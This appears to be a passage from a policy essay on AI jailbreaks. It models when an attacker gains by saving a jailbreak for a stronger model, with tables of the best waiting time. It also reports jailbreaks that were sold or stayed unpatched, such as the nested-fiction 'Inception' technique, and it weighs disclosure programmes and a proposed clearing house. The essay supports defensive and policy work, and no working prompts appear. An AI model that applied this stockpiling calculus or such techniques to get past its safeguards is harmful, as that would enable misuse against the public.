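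U(D) = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/T)

Decay reduces this value at a constant rate of (ln 2)/h per month. Better models increase it at a rate of 1/(T + D) per month, which shrinks as D grows because each further doubling adds less in proportion to what the attacker already has. The attacker should stop waiting when the two rates are equal:

1/(T + D) = (ln 2)/h, so D = h/ln 2 − T

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. With constant decay, h/ln 2 is also the average life of a jailbreak, so the attacker should wait only if that is longer than the time capability takes to double.

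The essay sets T to 4.3 months, which is how long the length of task that models can complete has been taking to double, according to the evaluator METR. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life (months) | Best wait (months) | Chance it still works by then | Expected value (use today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 78% | 1.04 |
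| 6 | 4.4 | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 | 13.0 | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 | 30.3 | 42% | 3.35 |

With a half-life of six months, the gain from waiting is small. The attacker gets 22% more on average but has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing, which might deter someone who dislikes risk. Waiting a full year would be worse than using the jailbreak on the first day.

This model uses the half-life of a secret jailbreak, which nobody has measured. It could be much longer than the half-life of a jailbreak the maker knows about. If secret jailbreaks lasted as long as the software exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied, the best wait would be about six and a half years.

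### How the answer depends on the assumptions

The essay acknowledges that a jailbreak's value may not grow in equal steps. If the value doubled whenever capability did, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always gain by waiting longer, but a criminal who needs money this year can't wait indefinitely. If the value stopped growing after one doubling, waiting more than 4.3 months would gain nothing, however long the jailbreak lasted. Open-weight models could also limit the value of waiting, because an attacker has little reason to jailbreak a closed model once a downloaded one can do the same harmful work.

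The rate of decay is unlikely to be constant either. An attacker who saves a jailbreak for a better model needs it to survive that model's release, when the maker is most likely to introduce new training and filters. Suppose a working jailbreak would be worth twice as much on the next model. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the jailbreak has a better than even chance of working on that model, whatever its monthly rate of decay before the release.

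Rival finders can remove the reason to wait. Suppose a jailbreak would have a half-life of six months if only the maker's routine improvements threatened it. If a rival is as likely to find it and use it up in any given month as those improvements are to break it, the combined half-life is three months, and the best wait falls from 4.4 months to less than a day. The essay includes discovery by other people in its half-life but treats that half-life as fixed. In practice, each attacker who expects rivals to use the jailbreak soon has a reason to use it sooner, which gives the rivals less reason to wait as well.

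The model also treats using a jailbreak as a single event. The essay suggests that well-funded groups might limit their use rather than stop, and an attacker who used a jailbreak rarely and carefully might get some value now while keeping most of its future value.

Some attackers sell access to their jailbreaks instead of saving them for later. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Selling access exposes a jailbreak to more people and makes a patch more likely, so Trim apparently preferred to earn money now. We can't infer much from one seller about how many others are saving jailbreaks, since those attackers would try to avoid notice.

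### What public attacks leave out

If some attackers are waiting, public attacks understate what attackers can do, and safeguards look stronger than they are. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* describes two groups that could cause this. It says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks. Others could build strong jailbreaks but haven't tried, because current models aren't useful enough to them. Even if nobody has a stockpile, this second group could produce new attacks when better models arrive.

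Both explanations predict a burst of strong jailbreaks soon after the release of a much more capable model. So does a third, that researchers and hobbyists pay most attention to new models. Counting jailbreaks after a release therefore can't show whether attackers had saved them. Logs would be better evidence if they showed that someone had tested the same unusual technique on an older model and then stopped using it.

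The evidence is firmer that legitimate testers know of more jailbreaks than the public does. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty and outside testers have found jailbreaks that they reported only privately. 0DIN, a company that tests models against known jailbreaks, claims in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it had eleven jailbreaks when the Fable 5 bypass was in the news. 0DIN has a commercial interest in that claim, and a tester's private collection doesn't show that criminals have the same attacks. But it does show that the number of published jailbreaks is a poor measure of the total.

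### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

People who find a jailbreak and want it fixed often have nowhere suitable to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the reporting options at five companies as of August 2026. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety organisation, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

| Company | Way to report a jailbreak | Main limits |
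|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty | The company must accept the finder, who signs a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | Open programme | No payment, but no secrecy agreement either |
| OpenAI, for weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty | The company must accept the finder, who signs a secrecy agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
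| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | Its bug bounty excludes problems with the model |
| Meta | None listed | Excludes jailbreaks from reports of security flaws |

Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That is too optimistic if "class" means an underlying weakness. *Rapid Response* blocked most variants of each attack, which is a good reason to accept reports, but Google is right that such patches don't remove the weakness.

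Companies may also have legal reasons to ignore reports. In 2024 legal scholars warned that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove that the developer was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this could explain some of the silence, though understaffed safety teams could explain it too.

Even an official report does not guarantee a lasting fix. In March 2025 the CERT Coordination Center began telling AI companies about two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots with almost the same wording. It published a general description, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), on 25 April, 50 days after it first contacted most of the companies. The notice lists seven companies that the center had notified. Only DeepSeek had sent a statement, in which it called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture.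 According to the notice, various companies had changed their services to stop the attacks.

One of the two jailbreaks, called "Inception", wraps one fictional scenario inside another. In November 2026 a researcher tried a jailbreak of the same name on Claude and found that the same prompts still worked, although Anthropic had marked the report "resolved", according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). The only evidence for this is the researcher's own account. If this is the jailbreak from the 2025 notice, it was still working about 19 months after the public description. Anthropic may have closed the report without a fix, or a fix may have later stopped working.

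### Why companies ask for secrecy, and for how long

The main reason for confidentiality is that criminals could use a jailbreak before the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They also report Anthropic's view that companies need legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting jailbreaks, because a malicious finder might otherwise sell one on the black market.

Critics object to secrecy with no time limit. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Someone who finds a jailbreak may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Governments and the public cannot learn how many jailbreaks people report or how long repairs take. Each company also grades the reports itself, often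 by unpublished criteria, and has a reason to play down jailbreaks that would embarrass it.

The companies' best argument for keeping attacks secret permanently is that many patches don't last. If a patch blocks only the exact wording of a prompt, publishing that prompt shows attackers what to reword. But this justifies withholding prompts and detailed methods, not everything about a report. A company could disclose that testers had found a universal jailbreak, how serious it was and how many days it took to fix, without helping anyone recreate it.

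Strict secrecy can also drive away the people a company needs. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on Hacker News objected to its secrecy agreement, and one user with relevant interests said signing was "a lot to ask". People who refuse to sign may publish their attacks on social media instead, which gives the company no time to prepare a patch.

Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with hacking shows that less secrecy is possible. Anyone can submit a report, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure after the June controls, since the programme for biological and chemical weapons remains closed. The programmes may also differ because defenders can often repair software that a jailbroken model has attacked, but nobody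 can take back instructions for a biological weapon.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave first ask companies to limit secrecy agreements to prompts and harmful outputs, publish their criteria for severity, accept reports all year and share data about jailbreaks with each other. In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to handle reports:

1. A finder sends the jailbreak to the organisation, which checks who the finder is.
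2. Specialists rate the jailbreak on a scale that applies to every company.
3. The organisation tells all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and gives the companies a limited period to fix it.
4. When that period ends, it pays the finder a reward from a fund that the companies finance and helps the finder publish safely.
5. It publishes totals for each model, including how many jailbreaks people reported and how long repairs took.

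The published repair times would be especially useful for estimating how long jailbreaks last. If the organisation retested previously reported jailbreaks on each new model, it could also show whether patches still worked and check a claim like Pliny's without releasing the jailbreak.

Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center. But the center's experience in 2025 suggests that companies may not respond when an outside body contacts them. A clearing house would probably need agreements with the companies, or a law requiring them to reply.

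It would also store many of the world's most dangerous jailbreaks in one place, which would make it a target for theft. No deadline would be long enough for a jailbreak that also works on open-weight models, because the models' makers can never patch every copy.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

A finder who has reported a jailbreak still has to decide whether to publish it. Publication gives the same knowledge to people who want to misuse a technology and to people who want to prevent misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at the University of Oxford, ask which side gains more and identify several conditions that affect the answer.

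| Condition | A jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Probably, if it combines well-known techniques; perhaps not, if it took experts months to develop |
| How easily can attackers use it? | Anyone can copy a finished prompt, but rebuilding an attack from a general description takes skill |
| Will publication bring more people to work on a defence? | Yes, but only the maker can change the model |
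| Does an effective defence exist? | Partly, since a patch may stop the text but leave the technique working |
| How easily can the defence reach everyone who needs it? | Very easily, because the maker can update the model for all users |

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research should follow the customs of software security, where disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. Software makers can usually repair a flaw, whereas much misuse of AI exploits people and institutions that nobody can patch. Jailbreaks resemble software flaws more than propaganda-writing tools do, because the developer can at least change the model.

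However, the public gains less from the details of a jailbreak than from those of a software flaw. Administrators have to know about a software flaw to install the patch, but users of a hosted model have no patch to install, so a private report can bring most of the defensive benefit. Publishing the prompt as well mainly helps attackers, other companies with the same weakness and researchers working on defences, and the finder can tell those companies and researchers privately.

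The case for publishing is stronger if the maker ignores a private report, because the report then helps nobody and publicity may be the only way to get the jailbreak fixed. It is also stronger if criminals already have the jailbreak, since secrecy then keeps it mainly from defenders. The timing model matters partly because a researcher's silence gives less protection when attackers have saved more jailbreaks.

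The last condition favours secrecy for an open-weight model, but attackers who can fine-tune away its refusals gain little from a jailbreak. Publishing the jailbreak would do more damage if it also worked on a well-protected hosted model.

Finders can also publish results without publishing the attack. FAR.AI named the models it had broken and estimated what each jailbreak cost, which put pressure on the companies without giving anyone a working prompt. Even this helps attackers a little, because they learn which model to try first.
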